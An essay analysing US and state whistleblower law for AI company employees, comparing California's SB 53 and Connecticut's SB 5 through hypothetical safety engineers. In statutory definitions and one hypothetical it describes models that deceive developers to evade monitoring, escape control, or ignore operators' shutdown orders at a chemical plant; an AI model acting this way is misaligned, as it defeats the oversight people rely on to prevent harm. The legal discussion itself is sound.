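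When an AI company goes public, its employees gain all of these protections without having to renegotiate anything, and old arbitration clauses stop applying to their fraud retaliation claims. Coverage normally begins when the company's registration takes effect, because that is when it must start reporting to the SEC. Filing for a listing is not enough. An employee who objects to a false statement in the draft prospectus and loses her job before the registration takes effect may therefore have no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley. She would be better protected if she had first written to the SEC, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 separately protects people who report securities violations to the agency, and it applies to private companies too.

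### A dangerous model that breaks no law

The safety engineer from earlier, whose tests show that a new model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen, has signed a broad NDA and wants to warn a federal agency. Leaving California's act aside, we can suppose that she knows of no law her company has broken.

Rule 21F-17 does not protect her, because a warning about a pathogen is not a communication about a possible securities violation. The rule also does not cover warnings sent to a health or security agency. The trade secret immunity does not apply either, because it requires a "suspected violation of law". If she really suspects something is illegal, she can take the results to a lawyer to find out, but if the lawyer tells her that the company has done nothing unlawful, she can't then rely on the immunity to warn the agency.

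The labour act probably protects her if she and two colleagues complain that the company punishes safety staff who report bad results, because they are talking about their own working conditions. They can probably mention the pathogen tests as the reason for the dispute, but they couldn't safely publish the details. A warning she writes alone about a danger to the public looks more like the complaint about patient care that the NLRB left unprotected in the nursing home case. If she supervises her colleagues, the act doesn't protect her at all.

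Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect her even if the company is listed, because the danger is not a fraud. Even with all four laws, her NDA still appears to forbid the warning, and she can only hope that a court would decline to enforce it. Bullock and Arnold favour the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, largely because it would protect reports of such dangers directly.

### When the company misleads investors

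Now suppose the company is raising money and tells investors that the model has passed all its biosecurity tests. The engineer knows that it failed. The statement may be securities fraud, so the test results are now evidence of a possible violation. The company can't use her NDA to impede a report to the SEC, and the trade secret immunity covers her if she sends the results in confidence for that purpose. If the company is listed, Sarbanes-Oxley also protects her when she tells her manager. Her position under the labour act stays the same.

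A similar case at Google involved no danger to life. In 2018 the company found a software flaw that had exposed private user data on its social network, Google+. Shareholders alleged that an internal memo had warned executives about the consequences of disclosing the flaw. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the shareholders could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The flaw was a privacy problem, but a reasonable employee could have reported the company's silence about it as a possible securities violation.

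A company can have an unsafe model without having said anything misleading about it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company's silence can be this kind of fraud only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Vague assurances are also poor evidence, because courts usually treat a claim such as "we take safety seriously" as corporate optimism that no reasonable investor relies on. A claim that the model passed a named test is much more useful to a whistleblower, because it is either true or false. The falsehood must also matter to investors, and one that hides a flaw that could bring lawsuits or delay a major release probably would.

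The engineer may have trouble finding out what her company told investors, because private companies present their plans in confidential meetings and documents that safety staff rarely see. Going public gives employees evidence as well as rights, because a listed company must publish its prospectus and regular reports, which she can compare with her own results.

The SEC may be receptive to such reports even while it brings fewer cases. Bracewell says the agency still lists disclosures about AI among its priorities, and Sher Tremonte's *Fall 2026 Update on SEC and CFTC Enforcement* (2026) describes recent fraud charges over companies' conduct before they went public. According to Whistleblower Network News, Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, says the safest way to report AI safety concerns is an anonymous complaint to the SEC or to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission,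 which regulates derivatives.

That is sensible advice for someone who has found a false statement, but it sends a warning about public safety to an agency whose job is to protect investors. The SEC can punish the company for the lie and make it correct the record, but it has no general power to keep a dangerous model off the market. If the company had told investors that it planned to release the model despite its failed biosecurity tests, the engineer would have no fraud to report, and her NDA would still forbid her to warn anyone else.

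## What does California's frontier AI law forbid in a contract?

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code bars developers of the largest AI models from using contracts to block certain warnings. An engineer whose NDA forbids her to warn anyone about a dangerous but lawful model is therefore better off in California. The section came from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), by state senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

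In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early draft, the bill's sponsors argue that AI researchers will probably be the first to notice a serious risk, and that broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements can keep them from telling the government. But that draft banned only rules, regulations and policies that prevented disclosure, and Wiener added contracts later.

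The final act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the Business and Professions Code and the whistleblower protections to the Labor Code. The Transparency Act requires developers to publish and report how they manage severe risks. It defines some terms differently from the whistleblower provisions.

### Which contracts the section bans

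Under subdivision (a), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" certain information to certain people.

The verbs "make" and "adopt" apply to handbooks, and "enter into" applies to contracts, so a developer breaks the law as soon as it signs a contract of this kind, even if nobody ever tries to report anything. The verb "enforce" extends the ban to older agreements. Suppose an engineer promised in 2024 not to disclose confidential information to any third party. Her employer did not violate section 1107.1 by signing, since the section did not exist yet, but it would break the law if it sued her in 2027 over a protected letter to the Attorney General. It is less clear whether a threatening letter from the company's lawyers counts as enforcement, because the SEC's Rule 21F-17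 mentions threats explicitly and section 1107.1 does not.

The word "prevents" could cause more trouble. A flat ban on disclosure clearly prevents it. But if a clause requires the engineer to give the legal department ten days' notice before reporting, the company could argue that it only delays her. Rule 21F-17 uses the broader word "impede", and Connecticut's legislature also chose different wording. The engineer could answer that section 5 of SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and that a duty to warn the company first would defeat those purposes.

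Subdivision (a) also covers a contract that "retaliates against a covered employee for disclosing" the information. The phrase is odd because retaliation usually comes from managers. Read strictly, it might not cover a manager who fires a whistleblower without acting under any rule or policy. Courts are unlikely to read it that way, since later subdivisions plainly assume that an employee can sue over being fired or disciplined.

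The law's ban on contracts that retaliate against employees for disclosures may help employees with equity. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* notes that the law does not mention equity clawbacks of the kind OpenAI threatened. But a clause that cancels the vested units of anyone who reports a danger fits the ban's wording almost literally. OpenAI's other threat, to cancel the units of people who refused to sign its release, is harder to fit under the ban because refusing to sign is not a disclosure.

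### Who can speak

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals the weights of a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model) without authorisation, and this leads to death, bodily injury, or property damage or loss.
- A catastrophic risk, defined below, materialises and causes harm.
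- The developer loses control of a foundation model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A foundation model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

As LawAI explains, the definition of a covered employee could include a large share of a company's staff or only a handful. On a broad reading, it includes anyone who works on information security, since their work arguably addresses the risk of stolen weights. This argument is stronger under the Labor Code, which counts thefts that cause only property loss, than under the Business and Professions Code, which does not. On a narrow reading, the definition includes only members of the safety team, or only those who work on catastrophic risks.

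Subdivision (a) protects reports of danger from a catastrophic risk, which exists before any harm does. It does not mention critical safety incidents. The list of those incidents determines who can report, but some critics have misread it as limiting what they can report. San Francisco Public Press writes that employees are mostly protected only after someone has been hurt. When the paper asked Wiener whether the law protected people who spoke up before the harm, he answered, "I think it would be before or after", and the text supports him.

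Subdivision (d) may help employees find out whether they are covered. It requires a developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. An employee who has received and acknowledged a personal notice has good evidence that her employer considers her covered, but a posted notice doesn't show which employees are covered.

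The definition of "covered employee" does not mention former employees, which is a serious problem for exit agreements. A separation agreement mostly restricts what an employee says after she leaves, when she is no longer responsible for assessing anything. A developer could argue that the section protects only disclosures she makes while employed. She could reply that she was still a covered employee when the company entered into the contract, and that the sponsors complained about non-disparagement agreements, which companies often present at exit. Her reading seems better, but the legislature could have settled the question by mentioning former employees. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) notes that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act explicitly covers them.

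### Who can receive the report

A covered employee can report inside the company to her superiors or to a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Outside the company, she can report to a federal authority or "the Attorney General". Luskin asks whether this means California's Attorney General or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because SB 53 elsewhere requires the Attorney General to report annually to the state's governor and legislature. She could report to the federal Attorney General under either reading, since that office would count as a federal authority.

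Luskin and LawAI both doubt whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", a term the act does not define. An engineer would probably be safer writing to a federal agency first. She would also need to be careful about reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public but is not on the list of recipients.

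The engineer can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. An existing statute requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI is a little too harsh in criticising the AI law for not requiring confidentiality when employees report to the state. LawAI also worries that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, and that concern is harder to answer.

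### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The engineer needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

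- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives expert instructions for releasing a nerve agent in an underground station, with details that no textbook or website provides. The company's chemists estimate that one release would kill or seriously injure 60 people. This is a catastrophic risk if such an attack is foreseeable and the risk of it is material. It would not be a catastrophic risk if the estimate were 45 people per attack, even if the chemists expected ten separate attacks and 450 victims in all, because the threshold applies to each incident separately.

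The tester needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so her colleagues' estimate should be enough even if it later turns out to be wrong. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the burden when she told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. But if the estimate ranged from 40 to 70 victims, the tester could not be confident that the section protected her.

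The report must also concern a "specific and substantial danger." In July 2025, the draft bill protected any report that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The later wording probably excludes general fears, such as a belief that AI is advancing too fast.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. LawAI reads the definition as excluding any attack that a human directs, however large. But the words "no meaningful human oversight" may be slightly broader, covering an attack in which a criminal types one instruction and leaves an AI agent to break into banks for a week with hardly any supervision.

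The definition also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from the lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that such activity can be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

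A fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage toward the $1 billion threshold. If an autonomous cyberattack destroyed $200 million of a bank's property and its shares lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count. San Francisco Public Press misreads this rule as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover in court.

The Labor Code definition favours employees in that it refers to foundation models of any size, while most of the developers' duties concern only frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Wiener said at a hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), that the whistleblower protections applied to smaller models as well. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so a company that makes only small models is exempt.

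### Reports of broken laws

The engineer can also report that the developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, without having to show that the violation itself could kill more than 50 people.

Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

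The framework gives employees the most practical protection. If a large developer's framework promises a biosecurity test before every release and the company skips one, an engineer can report the broken promise without estimating how many people the model might kill. A company can make such reports less likely by promising less, because the act does not set a standard for how strict the framework must be.

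Subdivision (b) also forbids frontier developers to sign contracts that would stop covered employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. Those reports can concern any violation of state or federal law and go to any government or law enforcement agency. A contract therefore cannot stop a covered employee from telling the SEC about securities fraud or telling the Office of Emergency Services that the developer failed to file a required incident report.

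Section 1102.5 already banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented such reports, and workers had relied on California's whistleblower law to challenge Google's confidentiality agreement. Subdivision (b) removes any doubt about contracts, at least for covered employees at frontier developers. But it only forbids developers to "enter into" such contracts and doesn't mention enforcing existing ones. If an agreement from 2024 blocks a report of securities fraud, the employee may have to argue that enforcing it violates Section 1102.5.

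Employees whom the new act does not cover keep their rights under section 1102.5, including the right to report violations of the act. For example, a salesperson at OpenAI can tell the Attorney General that the company lied about its safety tests, but neither statute clearly protects her if she reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law.

### What an employee can get from a court

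The remedies are more useful to an employee who wants to stop the developer from punishing or suing her than to one who wants compensation. The court may order the developer to pay a winning employee's reasonable attorney's fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

The law also shifts the burden of proof in her favour. Suppose she writes to the Attorney General, and four days later the company fires her for sending a work file to her personal email. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. It would probably fail to prove this if it had let her colleagues do the same.

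She can also ask the superior court for an injunction while her case is pending. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding whether temporary relief is fair, it must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" as well as the direct harm. A company could not defeat her request just by pointing out that she had already spoken, since a lawsuit against her might frighten employees still deciding whether to speak. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, although appeals normally suspend a court's orders.

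If the engineer's contract has an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator might decide her main claim, even if a judge first grants her temporary protection. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits such clauses, whereas the proposed federal act would void them.

Commentators disagree about whether a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can win damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees, while LawAI expects that damages could also be available. Section 1107.1 expressly provides only for fees and injunctions, but subdivision (j) preserves every other remedy under state law. LawAI is probably right, because California already lets employees sue for damages when an employer fires them in violation of public policy.

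The state can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI traces this penalty to section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 has none of its own, so a developer might argue that the penalty does not apply when the employee reported a danger that broke no law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes. SB 53's larger penalty, up to $1 million, applies to large developers that fail to publish required documents, report incidents, tell the truth about risk or follow their own frameworks. It does not directly cover suppressive contracts, but it might apply if a developer broke a promise in its framework not to use them.

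### What happens to the forbidden clause

Section 1107.1 does not contain the word "void", so a court would have to turn to California's general contract law. Under the Civil Code, a term is unlawful if it conflicts with an express provision of law. If a contract has both lawful and unlawful objects, and a court can separate them, the unlawful part is void and the rest remains valid. The code also bars people from using a private agreement to override a law made for a public reason.

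If a developer sued the nerve-agent tester for writing to the Attorney General, a court would very probably refuse to enforce her NDA against that letter. The same NDA would still bar her from selling the model's weights to a competitor. California courts occasionally enforce an illegal agreement, mainly when refusing would hurt the people the law was meant to protect. That exception would not help the developer, because this law protects the employee. The lawsuit would also be a new violation, since the section forbids the company to enforce such a contract.

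The result is close to that of the British statute, but a British employee can read in the statute itself that the term is void. A Californian has to combine section 1107.1 with the Civil Code and predict how a judge would rule, and few engineers could do that without a lawyer.

Contracts with the federal government could weaken the protection further. Under section 5, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a defence contract required a developer to keep certain test results from everyone outside the Pentagon, the developer could argue that its staff had no right under SB 53 to send those results to California's Attorney General.

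### The dispute over the limits

Most of these limits were added in the last weeks before the bill passed. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) counted some contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees. The July draft covered every employee of a large developer and also banned contracts that silenced outside firms hired to assess catastrophic risks. The September amendments removed contractors, which left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

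LawAI considers the exclusion of contractors a particularly strong limitation, because AI companies use them for important long-term work, including safety testing. Some contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage to San Francisco Public Press, saying that protecting too many people would lead more of them to take unfair advantage. He also said that AI companies worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them "in public or in private".

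Gandhi's concern is less persuasive because the section does not protect leaks to the press, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports to the state from California's public records law. A contractor who wrote to the Attorney General would therefore reveal little to competitors. An unfounded report from a contractor could still cause an expensive investigation, but so could one from an employee.

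Limiting protection to employees in safety roles is easier to justify. LawAI acknowledges that these employees are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. But an engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger by accident must work out whether her job qualifies her for protection before she reports it.

The threshold of 50 victims is the hardest limit to defend. The July draft set it at 100, and the Assembly committee wrote that a high threshold captured "only the most dire situations". Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce also wanted a clear standard, because researchers often disagree about what is risky. But LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects workers who report a serious danger to even one person. The final bill lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped language that would have counted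 harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The tester who expected 450 victims from ten nerve-agent attacks would have had a much better case under the July wording.

The business groups also argued that California didn't need special whistleblower rules for AI. They said a state law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected reports of danger to public health. Neither would help the tester much, because her own workplace is safe and the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley is about fraud. The sponsors replied, persuasively, that in older industries a serious hazard usually breaks some safety rule, so reporting it is already protected, but AI has few such rules.

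### Which companies the law covers

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is very likely out of date, because companies have since trained more powerful models. When Anthropic wrote in support of the bill in 2025, it described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern. Companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may not know whether her employer qualifies.

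Wiener told the Assembly that the law applies to any company doing business in California, wherever it is based. LawAI reads the whistleblower provisions more narrowly, as covering only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. On that reading, they probably would not protect Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on the disclosures received from covered employees. The report will contain only anonymised, combined information, and the act does not require it to cover the contracts those employees signed.

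## What does Connecticut's law forbid in a contract?

Connecticut bars frontier developers from writing contracts that let them punish employees for making certain reports. Unlike California, it does not clearly forbid contracts that only require employees to keep quiet. The rule is in section 2 of Public Act 26-15, also called Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), and took effect on October 1, 2026.

Section 2 fills about five of the act's 74 pages. Most of the rest covers subjects such as chatbots, social media and the use of AI in hiring. State senator James Maroney led the bill, which passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27. A different AI bill had failed the year before after he threatened a veto, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026).

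### How California's sentence changed

Section 2(b) of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce or enter into" any rule, regulation, policy or contract that permits it to punish people for protected reports.

Subdivision (1) concerns reports of lawbreaking. It bans terms under which the developer may "discharge, discipline or otherwise penalize any employee" for activity that section 31-51m, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects. Subdivision (2) concerns catastrophic dangers, including those that involve no lawbreaking. It bans terms under which certain people "may discipline or retaliate against" a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the issue she reported indicates such a danger.

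To show that a contract breaks Connecticut's law, an employee has to find a term that lets somebody punish her for reporting a danger. In California she only has to show that the contract keeps her from reporting it, because section 1107.1 bans a contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" a danger to certain recipients.

Connecticut's drafters seem to have worked from California's text, because they reused part of its list of people who can receive reports as a list of people who may not retaliate. Under California's law, a covered employee can report to a person with authority over her, or to a covered colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. Connecticut's law bars these same people from retaliating. It omits California's other recipients, the state Attorney General and federal authorities, presumably because they cannot discipline a company's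 staff.

As a result, subdivision (2) does not specify who must receive a report of a catastrophic danger. It refers only to "an issue reported by the covered employee". Read literally, that could include a letter to a newspaper. A court might infer that the legislature meant internal reports, since the people it names would normally receive them. A report to a federal agency is an intermediate case, and an employee would have a good argument that the act covers it, because the text does not limit her to internal channels.

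The list of those who may not retaliate probably includes the company itself, because the act defines "person" to include corporations, and an employer has authority over its employees.

### Reports of illegality under section 31-51m

Subdivision (1) depends entirely on section 31-51m, which FindLaw prints in full. That section covers any person "engaged in service to an employer", so a frontier developer's sales staff get the same protection as its safety team when they report a violation of the law. The limit to covered employees applies only to reports of catastrophic dangers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary applies it to this part of the act without that distinction.

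An employer may not punish an employee because she, or someone acting for her, reports "a violation or a suspected violation" of federal, state or local law to a public body, in writing or in person. The statute also protects her if a public body asks her to take part in an investigation, a hearing or a court case. She loses the protection if she knows her report is false. On its face, this standard is easier to meet than California's reasonable cause test, because an employee with weak evidence may still honestly suspect a violation.

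The public bodies are federal agencies and the state and local agencies defined in another Connecticut statute. California's Attorney General probably does not qualify. The employee's own manager does not qualify either, so section 31-51m does not protect someone who reports a crime only inside the company. It also does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

An employee whose employer punishes her can sue in the state's superior court, but she must first use any administrative procedure available to her. She must sue within 90 days of that procedure's final decision or of the violation, whichever is later. If no such procedure applies and her company fires her on January 5, 2027, she must sue by April 5.

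If she wins, the court can give her back her job and award lost wages, the benefits she would have had, legal costs and attorney's fees, but nothing else. If she would have earned $200,000 in salary and $200,000 in vesting equity during a year out of work, she can recover the salary. She can recover the equity only if it counts as one of her "employee benefits", a term the statute does not define. Suing also carries a risk, because the court may award fees to "the prevailing party", which could be the company. California's section provides only for a successful plaintiff to recover them.

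### Three clauses

Suppose the safety engineer with the pathogen results works in Stamford, Connecticut. She doesn't know of any law her company has broken, and she wants to write to a federal agency. Section 31-51m does not protect her, so she has to rely on what subdivision (2) forbids in her contract. The wording of the clauses below is invented.

Her contract might forbid disclosure without stating any consequence: "Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party." In California, this term would be unlawful to the extent that it stopped a covered employee from writing to the agency. Connecticut's law probably doesn't forbid it, because the clause doesn't authorize anyone to discipline her or retaliate against her. The company could still sue her for breach, since general contract law allows a claim for damages or an injunction even if the contract mentions neither.

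Many employee handbooks say that breaking a company agreement, such as a duty of silence, can lead to discipline, including dismissal. Section 2(b) applies to policies as well as contracts, so a court could read the handbook and the agreement together and find that they provide for punishment. A company that removed every mention of discipline from both documents would face less legal risk, even though its employees would know it could still fire them.

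Suppose the contract reads, "The Company may dismiss any employee who discloses Confidential Information to a third party." Section 2 probably forbids this clause to the extent that it covers protected disclosures, even though the clause does not mention whistleblowing, because a power to dismiss people for any disclosure includes a power to dismiss them for a protected one. Otherwise, section 2 would ban only clauses that openly allowed the company to punish whistleblowers, and no competent lawyer would write one. The company could fix the clause by adding a carve-out for protected reports.

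Subdivision (1) mentions the power to "discharge" an employee, and subdivision (2) does not. This difference probably doesn't matter either, because firing someone for making a report is the most familiar form of retaliation.

The hardest clause to judge is one that takes away equity: "If Employee discloses Confidential Information at any time, including after employment ends, Employee forfeits all vested units." If the company cancelled the engineer's units while she still worked there because she wrote to the agency, that would be retaliation in any ordinary sense. If her letter reported illegality, she could also rely on the words "otherwise penalize" in subdivision (1). The company might answer that general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to those before them, and that discharge and discipline both concern a person's job. But the legislature presumably added "otherwise"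 to stop employers from choosing a different punishment, and losing vested equity can cost an engineer far more than losing her job.

Her case is much weaker if she writes to the agency after leaving. By then nobody at the company has authority over her and, as in California, she may no longer count as a covered employee.

Section 2 may also fail to cover an agreement made by a developer's holding company. It binds the frontier developer, meaning the person that trains the model or sets out to, and it counts affiliates only to decide whether the developer is large. OpenAI's power to cancel vested units was in a holding company's agreement, and a developer with a similar structure could argue that it never made or entered into that agreement. The argument would be less convincing if the developer itself used the agreement to pressure employees, as OpenAI did in its exit letters.

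### The narrow reading and the broad one

On a narrow reading, section 2(b) bans only terms that give somebody the power to punish protected reports. The text supports this reading, and so does the comparison with California's law. Connecticut's legislators copied much of California's sentence but left out the word "prevents", which they could easily have kept.

The legislature's Office of Legislative Research (OLR), which explains bills to members, similarly described the April version as banning any contract that "allows" the developer to punish an employee (*An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) likewise describes a ban on "policies or contracts that allow retaliation".

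Other lawyers say the act bans retaliation itself. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) says it prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees. Pullman & Comley's *The 2026 Session of the Connecticut General Assembly* (2026) says developers "may not discharge, discipline, or penalize employees" for whistleblowing. Courts may come to apply the law that way, but neither firm mentions that section 2(b) is about rules, policies and contracts. If a manager fires the engineer without relying on any of these, section 2(b) does not literally cover the firing.

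The broad reading is based on the law's purpose. A law meant to protect whistleblowers would achieve very little if a company could avoid it by punishing people without writing anything down. The heading in OLR's analysis of the amended bill supports this reading, since it describes section 2 as a ban on "disciplining or penalizing a whistleblower employee". But OLR's April analysis has the same heading, and the text under it describes the narrower ban on contracts.

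The act's own notice requirement is a better argument for the broad reading. Section 2(d) requires developers to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities under this section". If section 2 only limited what companies could write in their documents, employees would have few rights for the notice to describe. The requirement makes more sense if employees have a right to report a catastrophic danger without being punished.

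However, section 31-51m already forbids employers from punishing reports of illegality. If subdivision (1) only forbade the same thing, the words "that provides that" would add nothing. On the narrow reading, subdivision (1) also lets the state act against a bad contract before it harms anyone.

Under a Connecticut statute, courts must interpret a law by starting with its text and its relationship to other laws. They may consider outside evidence, such as legislative history, only if the meaning remains unclear or the result would be absurd or unworkable. An employee could argue that it is unworkable to forbid contract terms that let an employer retaliate but allow the retaliation itself. She might well persuade a court, because the text is awkward and the notice duty supports her reading.

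An employee would find it harder to show that the act forbids a clause that requires silence but states no penalty. Even a complete ban on retaliation does not ban asking people to keep quiet. She would have to argue that a promise of silence has force only because the company can punish someone who breaks it, so every such promise implicitly provides for a penalty. But that is true of every contractual promise, and if the legislature had meant to go that far, it could have done so much more simply with California's wording.

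### Former employees and older contracts

Section 2 uses the definition of "employee" in section 31-51m, which describes someone "engaged in service to an employer". Neither section mentions former employees. On the narrow reading, an exit agreement can penalise a person for a report she makes after she has left. A company could even wait until after her last day to offer the agreement, so that she was no longer an employee when she signed. OpenAI's holding company gave people up to 60 days after they left to provide a release.

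Timing matters on the broad reading too. The engineer might report a suspected crime in March, resign in April, and lose her units in May because of the report. Subdivision (1) covers penalties imposed because an employee "has engaged in" protected activity, and she was an employee when she reported. A court that took the act's purpose seriously would not let the company escape by waiting a few weeks. If she instead resigns in April and reports in May, she can argue only that the term was in a contract she signed as an employee and would have discouraged her from reporting while she was there. That is a reasonable argument about the contract, but to accept it, the court would have to protect a report she made after she stopped being an employee.

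As in California, the ban on enforcing a forbidden term also covers contracts signed before the law took effect. If a 2024 contract lets the company dismiss anyone who discloses confidential information, the company cannot lawfully use that clause in 2027 against an employee who makes a protected report. The company might object that this changes a bargain made before the law existed, but the employee can reply that the law regulates only what the company does after it took effect.

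On the narrow reading, an old contract that contains only a duty of silence was never forbidden, so the ban on enforcement doesn't apply to it. On the broad reading, suing an employee over a protected report could itself count as penalising her. If she had reported a suspected crime to a public body, she might also be able to argue that the lawsuit violates section 31-51m.

Section 2, like California's section, does not contain the word "void". A court would probably still refuse to enforce a forbidden clause, but an employee would not learn that from reading the act.

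### What changed between April and the final act

According to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history, a committee sent its version to the Senate on April 2, 2026. On April 21, the Senate replaced the whole text with an amendment, which contains section 2 in its final form, and passed the bill the same day. The House agreed on May 1.

In March, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications firms, objected that an earlier draft of the bill used terms, such as "frontier developer" and "reasonable internal process", that were so imprecise that the bill would cover common tools such as customer service chat functions. The amendment kept both terms but cut back developers' duties. It is not clear who asked for those cuts.

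The April bill, also titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), would have required a large developer to investigate every report made through its internal channel. If a report was right, the company would have had to "immediately take action to eliminate such danger". The final act dropped both duties. It requires a developer to tell the employee what it has done in response to her report, but the developer could answer that it has done nothing.

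The bill also required the company to send monthly updates, while protecting the employee's anonymity, until it sent a final one with its conclusion. The act requires only "reasonable updates", though California still requires monthly ones. A company could defend a longer gap by saying that nothing had happened in its investigation, but the employee would have no way to tell whether that was true.

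The amendment also narrowed the April definition of catastrophic risk by removing incidents in which a model "evades the control of the frontier developer or user". California's definition includes such incidents, and Morrison Foerster points out that New York's frontier AI law does too.

This often won't matter, because a model that escapes and causes a disaster will probably do so through something else on the list, such as a cyberattack. But suppose a company lets a model run a chemical plant, and tests show that it sometimes ignores the operators' orders to shut down. An engineer has good reason to think that this could cause a leak that kills 60 people. The model has permission to use the plant's computers, so it isn't carrying out a cyberattack. In California she could report that it evades its user's control. In Connecticut she would have to argue that a human who did the same thing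 would be guilty of murder or assault, which is hard to do if the model intended no harm.

The omission is especially odd because the act's definition of a covered employee still includes people responsible for the risk of losing control of a model. Someone could therefore be covered because she works on that risk, even though the risk is not, by itself, one the act protects her for reporting.

The amendment also changed how the act treats hacking. The April bill referred to malicious activity meant to "collect, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy" computer systems or information. The final act defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that also impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. If an AI agent copied a bank's records and left everything working, that would not be a cyberattack under this definition, though it might still count as theft or extortion.

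The definition also changed from covering dangers from any foundation model in April to covering dangers from a "frontier model" in the final version. Section 2 does not define "frontier model", but the term presumably means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, Connecticut's law might not protect an employee who found that one of her company's smaller models could help someone make a nerve agent. California's whistleblower section applies to smaller models too.

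In April, both parts of the ban used the phrase "discharge, discipline or otherwise penalize". The amendment changed this to "discipline or retaliate" in the part on catastrophic dangers. An employee can argue that "retaliate" is at least as broad. But a company might argue that the legislature must have intended the new wording to change the meaning, and that the law now forbids fewer contract terms against people who report dangers than against people who report crimes.

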